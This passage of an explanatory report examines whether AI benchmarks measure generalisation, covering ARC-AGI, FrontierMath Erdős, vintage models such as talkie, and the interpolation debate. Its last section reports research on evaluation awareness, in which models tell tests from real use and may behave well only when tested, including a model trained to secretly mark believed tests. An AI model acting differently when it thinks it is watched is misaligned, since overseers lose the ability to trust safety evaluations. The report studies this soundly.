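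Systems built for these games also do well. A small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture won the 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56%. A high score on secret games can therefore come from preparing for that kind of game. The most informative score may be the first one, recorded before developers have had time to study the format.

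### Problems that nobody has solved

If a mathematical problem is open, no solution exists for a model to have read. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test made of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones. He included only problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

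One of the conjectures is about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of k numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ᵏ.

The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a program can check every step and no expert has to read each attempt. It gets one attempt to prove the conjecture and one to disprove it, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

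GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. To see how much luck could be involved, treat the problems as a random sample of n from a large population of similar ones, of which the model solved a share p. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

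For 2 problems solved out of 68, the interval runs from 0.8% to 10.1%. For a model that solved none, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The difference between Astra and any one of the others is therefore weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, the chance that a given one had solved both would be about one in four.

Repeat attempts provide better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on many of the problems, with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved the two problems it had originally solved in all six attempts at one and all four at the other. It also disproved the conjecture about sums in two of four attempts, and proved two other conjectures in one of three attempts each. This brought the total to 5 of 68 problems, but cost over $220,000 in computation, compared with about $20,000 for the main run.

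The interval of 1% to 10% covers only the luck of the draw, and several other things could move the result:

- Bloom did not draw the problems at random. He picked those he found most interesting and difficult, so there is no clear population to which the 3% applies.
- The problems are not independent. Seven concern the same kind of set, called a Sidon set, and a single new idea might settle all seven. Another three are rival answers to one question, of which at most one can be right.
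- The budget was partly a matter of chance. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the program metered its spending at about half the true rate. Astra disproved the conjecture about sums in the main run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. With a limit of $500 the score would have been 3 of 68.
- Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

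The last point means the test probably underestimates mathematical ability. However, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving even a famous open problem may take only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, rather than a new idea. In their first look at the repeated solutions, they found three distinct arguments among six disproofs of one conjecture and three among four proofs of another, so Astra was not simply reproducing one text each time. Specialists need time to judge how original those arguments are. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

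Within three months, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Solving a quarter of a list that Bloom had selected for difficulty is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. But 17 of 68 is not a model's score, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of failures.

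Failures matter because most attempts at such problems fail. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled before Astra's release. In it, 1% to 2% of attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Anyone who followed only the announcements would have guessed a much higher rate.

Later models may train on the published proofs of the solved problems, so Epoch AI proposes to leave out every problem solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. No model it had tested by the end of October had a published cutoff later than June 2026, so all 68 problems were still usable. Once cutoffs pass October, 51 or fewer will remain. Earlier models will have failed to solve those, so a better model could score lower on them than Astra did on the full list.

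### How long a new test lasts

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 from its release in 2019 until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and a year later The Decoder called both tests effectively saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate the best models. ARC-AGI-3 took about six months to saturate by its Provider Adapter scores. It has taken longer on the standard harness, where the best score reported by December was 81.2%. Developers with less computing power also took longer to reach high scores. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

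These short lifetimes don't by themselves support the claim that unseen tests are disappearing. A test can stop being useful because contamination makes good scores untrustworthy, or because models get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. If the material was new to the models, saturation means they have generalised successfully. Outsiders can't tell how much of each was involved with ARC-AGI-3.

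A secret set becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody leaks it, because developers can keep whichever version of a model scores best. The problem is worse for small sets. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of its private games. With 55 independent games, Hoeffding's margin is 18 points for one model and 27 points for 100 models tested on the same games. With 1,000 questions, the margins are 4.3 and 6.4 points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model and publishes the best result, and scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, that result will be about 10 points too high on average. The true excess is probably smaller, because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same games, and there would be none if ARC Prize tested each model only once.

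Testing a commercial model involves sending the questions to its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies don't normally train on questions sent this way, but they held back some extra GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the 55 games "semi-private" because testing exposes them to developers, and it keeps another 55, which only a few partners have received, for competitions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, was only partly secret from the start. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 hardest-tier problems that Epoch AI uses for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself.

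New tests aren't cheap, but the cost is small by the standards of AI companies. The Foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people and paid each at least $115 per session. Those fees came to at least about $56,000, on top of the designers' wages. The final sets contain 135 games. Running Astra on the private games at its highest setting cost $26,098 on the standard harness, or about $475 per game, while people received roughly $13 per game. Independent testers may find it harder to pay for running the models than for writing the questions.

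Answers become harder to check as the questions get harder. A game automatically records whether the player has won, and most adults can check a school maths problem. Few people can judge an answer at the research level, and their time is limited. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Thirty referees read 39 attempted proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. At least one attempt received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system.

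Automatic checks save that labour but restrict what a tester can ask. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, uses problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems require a general proof and don't fit this format. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough, a fault similar to the one in SWE-bench Verified. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Lean can check much more of mathematics, but no equivalent exists for legal arguments or historical explanations.

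People can write new school maths problems indefinitely, and there will always be another election to forecast. But it is becoming harder to find a kind of task that is unfamiliar to the strongest models, that they can't yet do, and whose answers somebody can still check. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that it will require players to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The designers will have to find a way to score ideas they did not think of themselves.

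## Keeping whole subjects out of training

Tasks that are absent from the strongest models' training data are hard to find, but a researcher can instead pick an ordinary task and train a model without text on its subject. If the training data contains nothing about computers, a beginner's programming exercise belongs to a held-out domain, even if the exercise is public and years old. The simplest way to remove a subject is to train only on text from before a chosen historical date. Text from before 1930, for example, contains nothing about the Python programming language. Researchers call models trained this way vintage language models.

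### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, the largest such model its developers know of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

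They also trained a twin model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation (about 2 × 10²² operations by the formula C = 6WD). The two models differ only in their training text, so any large difference in their scores should come from that.

Levine and colleagues tested programming with the short Python tasks of HumanEval, using several pairs of vintage and modern models trained with different amounts of computation. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a task counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models solved far fewer tasks than the modern ones, though the share they solved rose slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

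The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a text by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. If a is 0 and z is 25, a letter in position x moves to

encoded position = (x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after z. The letter y is in position 24. Adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, so y becomes d. The vintage model copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. For d, this gives 3 − 5 = −2, which Python's remainder operation turns into 24, and d becomes y again.

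Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but the evidence is weak. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and flipping the right one gives a working decoder, so a model that copied the line and flipped a sign at random would succeed a third of the time. With 100 attempts, even a model that is usually wrong has a good chance of succeeding once. People had also written about ciphers long before 1930, so the model at most applied a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation. The evidence would be stronger if the model succeeded on most attempts and could also invert functions where changing one sign is not enough.

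Sloan argues in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026) that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and that talkie can't really do so. But that person would have a textbook and months of practice, while talkie had a few functions in a prompt.

Examples in training can teach a model much more than a description in the prompt. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on Form, a specialised language for algebra. A model with 8 billion weights, trained further on 4,633 checked examples, beat a model with 756 billion weights by more than 20 points. The larger model had only 6,000 characters of documentation to go by. The paper attributes the result to the larger model never having seen Form code, but that is doubtful because physicists have shared Form programs publicly for decades.

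The developer ricdomolm has since given talkie this kind of practice. *talkie-1930-coder* describes training both talkie and its twin on 100,000 records of software agents at work, then testing them on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real bugs that OpenAI audited. talkie solved an average of 20 problems over five runs (4.48%), and the twin about 26 over three runs (5.75%). Judging by the spread between runs, the difference is a little under two standard errors.

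By then programming was no longer a held-out domain for talkie, so the result measures how well it learned a new subject. A model that had read almost nothing from after 1930 learned to repair modern software nearly as well as one that had read the web, including code. But both solved so few problems that the scores could hide a real difference between them. The figures also come from the developer's own model card.

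### Why a vintage model scores lower

On ordinary benchmarks, talkie was close to its twin in language understanding and numeracy but well behind in knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions would have made no sense in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed them, the gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect the rest comes from transcription errors and a different mix of subjects.

All of talkie's training text began on paper, and software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes with old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same texts transcribed by people and by conventional software. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the software's transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on the human ones. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer transcription programs based on language models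 are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts that the training text is meant to exclude.

The style of the questions also matters. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They tested it and several other models on three versions of HellaSwag: the original, one without modern topics, and one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten in old-fashioned prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows accuracy in per cent.

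| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, 1.55 billion weights) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern, 4 billion weights) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, but rewriting the questions cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from about 16 points to less than 2. The rewritten version contains fewer than half of the filtered questions, so its difficulty may differ, but a change in difficulty can't explain why the modern models got worse while TypewriterLM improved. Unfamiliar English may therefore account for much of a vintage model's low score on a modern test.

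talkie is also a weak model by current standards, even on its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. On questions of period knowledge, *Chronologic* gives the chat version of talkie a score of 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its failure at Python could therefore be due to weakness in general, which the comparison with the twin only partly corrects for, because the twin trained on cleaner text.

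Levine and colleagues also used modern models to turn talkie into a chatbot. They first trained it on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, one earlier version answered in listicles. In a test by Luo and colleagues, the chat version gave the correct year and further details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, compared with 2.9% for the version without this training. Most of that rise probably comes from learning to answer questions, but the conversations with Claude may also have taught it some facts.

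Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of this stage by limiting their model's example answers to words from the original passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This reduced the modern language in the training data, but the better of their two chat versions recalled only 6.2% of events from before its cutoff.

### Later text in old collections

Some later text got past Levine and colleagues' filter, so their phrase for vintage models, "contamination-free by construction", describes the aim better than the result. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The version with 13 billion weights can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such details can come from a modern book with a wrong date in the catalogue, or from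 a new introduction in a reprint of an old book.

Asking the model is a poor way to find these leaks. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". So a model can have read about the war and still give an answer that seems to come from 1930. In Luo and colleagues' test, the chat version showed real knowledge of only about nine (0.9%) of 1,025 events after its cutoff. But by the same loose standard it also failed on nearly half of the events before the cutoff, so it could easily have read about other later events without being able to recall them.

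The leaks matter for the Python test only if they include code or explanations of programming. The known leaks concern politics and war, so leaks are unlikely to explain the results. Outsiders could not check this at launch because the developers had released the model but not its training text, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing talkie*.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes how much work a thorough check takes. He collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918 and searched them for signs of later text. Words that seem modern are unreliable signs, since "Stalin" was already a surname in the press in 1914 and "samolot" (aeroplane) was in use by 1918. Dates can also mislead. A loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and the transcription software had turned the year 1289 in an encyclopaedia into 1989. Kocur therefore combined safer markers, such as "Gestapo" and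 ISBNs, with supporting evidence from spelling and dates. After removing what he found, he estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is still later text from the Polish online library Wolne Lektury.

He then trained three models with 47, 107 and 349 million weights, for about $104 in total. The largest model predicted words from after 1918 less well than period words, by about 3.1 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. It therefore gave each letter of a modern word about a ninth of the probability it gave a letter of a period word. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. This suggests the cutoff had a large effect on vocabulary, though a vocabulary test can't detect a modern idea expressed in old words.

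Economic historians took a different approach with Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues describe as a family of models with 4 billion weights, 80 billion training tokens and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models with different cutoffs can help show where an ability came from. If it appears only in the models whose text mentions a certain invention, they probably learned it from that text. If more training improves it just as much in models with earlier cutoffs, general skill is a better explanation.

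### Withholding combinations

Researchers who filter real text can never be sure what the filter missed. Some avoid this problem by generating all the training data themselves, although that data is much simpler than language. They can then include every element of a task and withhold only some combinations. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes an early test of this kind by Lake and Baroni in 2018, in which a network had to turn commands into actions. For instance, a network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to carry out "jump twice".

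Behnia and colleagues used this design in their experiments on facts in different contexts, which showed the value of variety. Pairing 100 facts with ten kinds of context gave 1,000 combinations. At the lowest level of variety, training included 100 of them and the test could draw on the other 900. At the highest level, training included 900. Each fact and each kind of context appeared about equally often at every level, so differences in exposure to either can't explain why low variety led to failure.

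To find the cause, they trained new models on the least varied data but gave them some parts from a model already trained on varied data. With that model's token representations (the numbers that stand for each token inside the model), the new models learned to place facts correctly in unfamiliar contexts. To recall the right fact, they also needed its output layer. A network of this size could therefore express the general rule, but it did not learn the rule when trained only on few combinations. However, when a fact's position was the same in every context, low variety only slightly delayed learning.

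These networks had four layers and saw sequences of 50 tokens, so they may have little in common with a commercial model. Researchers can run a similar experiment with capable models if they invent something new. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) did this with made-up algorithms. One, called "vantril", counts the different digits in a number, so the vantril of 1,337 is 3. Another, "thulep", subtracts the smallest digit from the largest, so the thulep of 1,337 is 6.

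*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* reports that after a little training on these algorithms, capable models could also write them in some of nine other programming languages. A control model showed no such transfer. The models already knew the languages and how to work with digits, so they lacked only the link between the new name and each language. The experiment shows that capable models can make such a link from very little data, but it does not show that they could learn a new subject.

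### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers who have the training data can also leave it intact and look for the documents behind a particular answer. TypewriterLM's training text was supposed to end in 1913, but the model could answer questions about later events, including the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two answers to volumes of long-running series. The catalogue can list a volume under the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913.

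This search was manageable because so few volumes in the collection could contain the answer. In an ordinary training set, thousands of pages may discuss the same subject, and a text search can't tell which of them affected the model. One alternative is to estimate how the model would change without a given document. The standard estimate, called an influence function, is

change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/n) · g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

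Here n is the number of training documents. The gradient g lists how the loss on a text changes when each weight changes a little, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. H has one row and one column for each weight, so researchers have to approximate it for a language model. The result is large if the weight changes that make the document more predictable also make the answer more predictable, in which case removing the document would raise the loss on the answer.

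The estimate applies to small changes in the training data. If 1,000 pages explain how to solve a quadratic equation, removing any one of them has little effect, but removing all of them might leave the model unable to solve one. Retraining without the whole group shows whether it does. Kandpal and colleagues ran this kind of test by deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Tracing takes much less compute and can suggest which documents to remove, but it requires the full training data, which is public for the Pythia models.

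### Carrying the results over to the largest models

Success in a small restricted model would be stronger evidence about large models than failure is. If talkie could write original programs, a model trained with 300 times as much computation, about the amount Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, presumably could too. But talkie's failure doesn't show whether a larger vintage model would succeed, and the slow improvement with scale has been observed over too small a range to extrapolate that far.

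Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026. Their announcement still described this as a plan in mid-September, and the model seems not to have been released. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. By the formula for repeated text, four passes over a trillion tokens are as useful as about 3.7 trillion fresh ones, a ninth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. Text in other languages would add more, but a vintage model will probably remain far behind the leading models because there is not enough text from before 1931.

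A cutoff date also removes much more than the subject of the test. talkie's training text leaves out Python, along with nearly everything written since 1930 about electronics, formal logic and mathematics. When a current model attempts an open problem, it has been trained on almost everything people know about neighbouring problems. A closer comparison would be a model trained on a current collection with only programming removed.

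Finding the documents would cost far less than training the second model. A classifier with a billion weights needs about two operations per weight to read a token, so it could read 20 trillion tokens with 4 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1% of the 6.6 × 10²⁴ used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's would take 4.6 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million, not counting staff, failed runs and post-training. A leading closed model could cost many times more.

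Filtering errors also become more serious at this scale. If programming makes up 5% of 20 trillion tokens, a filter that finds 99.9% of it still leaves a billion tokens, five times as much text as Kim and colleagues used to train whole models. That might be enough to teach the basics. A failure at programming would still be informative, because the model would have had some help, but a success would not prove that it had generalised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. This test has the same problem, because many later books explain the theory and even a few misdated volumes could make a success worthless as evidence.

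Training pairs of smaller models would cost less. At the same prices, two models each trained with a hundredth of Nemotron 3 Ultra's computation would cost about $180,000 in total, and each would have about three times the computation of talkie. Researchers could train pairs at several sizes, removing programming from one model's training data in each pair, and see whether the gap between the two narrows as the models grow. Levine and colleagues' Python test already compares pairs in this way, but it removes everything after 1930 instead of only programming.

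## Whether it matters that a task was seen in training

Someone who wants help with programming would never choose a model whose developer had removed programming from its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues treat this as a fundamental objection to their own work. Developers may no longer aim only for models that can handle tasks unlike their training data. They can instead train models on all common tasks, and if the models then do what people want, it may not matter how shallowly they generalise.

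François Chollet, a critic of language models who designed the first ARC-AGI test, acknowledged in a remark quoted by Willison (2024) that memorisation can be tremendously useful for known tasks and works "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty". Richard Sutton, another critic and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in a 2025 interview that the dream behind large language models is to teach a system everything in advance so that it never has to learn on the job. He doubts this is possible.

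### How far coverage can go

The objection is most persuasive if it doesn't require training to cover every task. Suppose the k-th most common kind of task makes up a share of all requests proportional to 1/k^1.5. The exponent is invented, but many human activities follow a similar pattern. Training on the 10,000 most common kinds would then cover 99.2% of requests. Developers could also find out where their models fail and add training examples for those tasks. The models would only have to handle new cases of familiar kinds, and developers can test this on a held-out sample. Most patients would likewise prefer a surgeon who has done the same operation hundreds of times.

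Reducing the uncovered share from 0.8% to 0.08%, however, would require covering a million kinds of task instead of 10,000, assuming the same invented exponent. Whether the remainder matters depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose 0.8% of requests are uncovered, and a model fails on 30% of those and 1% of the rest. If every failure is equally harmful, the uncovered requests account for about a fifth of the total harm. If failures on uncovered requests are 100 times as harmful, those requests account for 96%.

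Failure on rare requests matters more in some fields than in others. A bad poem in an unusual metre does no harm, but in driving or medicine an unusual case can be both the hardest to handle and the most dangerous to get wrong. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), by Leech and colleagues, points out that safety in such fields depends on a system's worst performance, and that performance gets worse as cases become less like the training data. It adds that modern systems tend to be overconfident even on familiar kinds of data, so a user may get no warning of a mistake. According to the forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Sutskever once compared language models to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable.

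Sutton replies, much as Saha and Choudhury do, that the world is too big to teach in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like, which no training set could have included. A defender of coverage could answer that the user can put this information in the prompt. That would often work, but the model would then have to use information it has never seen. The task is partly familiar, because the model has practised reading instructions many times. The remaining disagreement is about how far that practice carries over to unusual instructions.

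### Chollet's definition of generalisation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished two meanings of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For example, suppose a developer studies the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and trains a model on thousands of similar ones. The private games are still new to the model, so success on them is system-centric generalisation. But it is not developer-aware generalisation if the developer anticipated their rules.

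Chollet includes the developer because a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We assume that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. But a chess program whose developers did the learning may play better than any person and be unable to learn anything else.

He also distinguished degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developer could not foresee, as when a robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

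Covering more tasks gives a model local generalisation on more of them. High scores on a long list of benchmarks are by themselves only weak evidence of how the model will do on a task outside the list, because the developer knows the listed tasks beforehand and can prepare for each one. Leech and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on most tasks fell by 20% to 60% when researchers tested models on problems constructed to be new to them. But the strongest models did only slightly worse on the new school maths problems in GSM1k, so the size of the drop depends on the model and on how different the new problems are.

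Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to that, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. We can judge the coverage objection without settling this, because a company whose invoices change format every month needs a model that adapts, whether or not that ability counts as intelligence.

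Sutton goes further than Chollet and argues that even success on varied problems may not show generalisation. If only one rule fits all the training problems, a model that fits them must find that rule. Generalisation matters when several rules fit and only some of them work elsewhere. A simple case is a model that has to learn a function from four examples, in which the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 each give the same number back. Both of these rules fit:

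f(x) = x

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For an input of 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 28. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the general point that two predictors can fit the same training data, have comparable guarantees for new cases of the same kind, and still give different answers on other kinds of cases.

Sutton claimed that nothing in the standard training algorithm favours a rule that generalises, and that researchers adjust their systems until one generalises. Patel objected that models had progressed from simple addition to Olympiad problems that require many different techniques. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had already been trained on. This is a reason to doubt any one result, but it isn't evidence that the models failed to generalise. Sutton's reply is also harder to apply to the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra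 solved, since no solutions had been published.

### The dispute over interpolation

In the remark Willison quoted, Chollet also said that language models work by interpolation, meaning they fill in the gaps between training examples. On this view, more text makes a model more useful by narrowing the gaps. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that models almost never interpolate, at least by the usual geometric definition.

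By that definition, a new case is interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside. If each case is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training example to the largest. If each case is a point on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

With many dimensions, almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training cases. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each case, which allows 1,048,576 combinations, and a model trains on all of them except one. The missing combination still lies outside the hull. Each training case shares at most 19 features with it, so any weighted average of training cases also averages at most 19 shared features and can't equal the missing combination, which would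 need all 20.

Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem about random points in a ball with d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷, though the theorem is exact only as the number of dimensions grows without limit. Images showed the same pattern. Using 30 of the 512 numbers by which a trained network represents a picture, about 14% of the handwritten digits in the test set fell inside the hull of the training pictures, compared with at most 1% of the test pictures in two sets of photographs.

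Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at the last hidden layer, the network's final internal representation before its answer. Most test cases there lay inside the hull, so whether a network interpolates depends on where someone measures. He also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Both papers conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

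Whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data is also a poor guide to whether a task is new. If someone records their positions while walking around a circular track, each new position lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, even if it is a centimetre from one of them. Conversely, someone who has studied water only at −10 °C and 20 °C has never seen it melt, although the melting point lies between those temperatures.

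Spiesberger and colleagues reply that even perfect interpolation may not be as good in practice as generalising to unfamiliar tasks, and they cite Balestriero and colleagues in support. The cited paper is weak support, because by its geometric definition an ordinary reworded exercise would usually count as extrapolation. A more useful approach is to compare a test question with the training examples that help most and ask what a model would still have to work out. Their other reply, which doesn't depend on geometry, is that developers who have given up keeping test material separate from training data should say so when they report scores.

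### Safety tests

Safety testers often want to know what a model would do in situations they can't safely create. For example, they may want to know whether an agent would misuse access to a company's email. They simulate the situation and count how often the model misbehaves. Hoeffding's inequality can then bound the error in the measured rate for similar simulations, but not for real use. If the model can distinguish simulations from real use, it may behave well only in the simulations.

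Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and there is good evidence that models have some of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. It also cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

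A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. But the question may have prompted the model to consider the possibility, so the 45.5% doesn't show how often it had recognised a test while working.

Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are also unreliable because models make them in real conversations too. Donnelly and colleagues used another model to search for such remarks in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B. It found them in 14% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 7.5% of answers to StrongREJECT, a similar set, and 9.5% of answers in real user chats. Some of those users may have been trying to trick the chatbot, which would make their messages look like tests.

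Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internal states whether it takes a prompt for a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined could be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7. But the states could differ because the prompts are worded differently, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to add the symbol § to its answer when it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal states, and none was consistently better than chance.

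It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies found that models refuse more often when they remark that they are being tested. This alone doesn't show that recognising a test causes refusal, because the most blatantly harmful requests may both look like tests and draw refusals. Altering models' internal states did change how often they complied with harmful requests, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

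Training text could contribute to the problem, because researchers publish their safety tests and descriptions of how models behaved in them. Donnelly and colleagues showed that such text can affect a model. They trained Qwen on 164,470 invented documents, about 90 million tokens, describing a fictional family of models that add § whenever they believe they are being tested. Qwen then began adding the symbol too. Further training on examples made it do so more consistently and removed most of its talk about tests. When a prompt identified the finished model as a member of the fictional family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its MMLU answers but only 5% of its HarmBench answers. Telling it that it was being tested raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

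This shows that a model can learn from descriptions how to behave in a test, but not that released models have done so, because the invented documents were concentrated in a separate stage of training and described one simple habit. Web crawls very probably contain descriptions of real safety tests, but none of these studies searched a released model's training data for them or measured their effect. Spiesberger and colleagues' method for searching Olmo 3's data would also work for safety tests. Removing the descriptions might not stop a model from recognising tests, though, since it can also do so from an exam-like format or an implausible story.

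### Which uses of a score need evidence of generalisation

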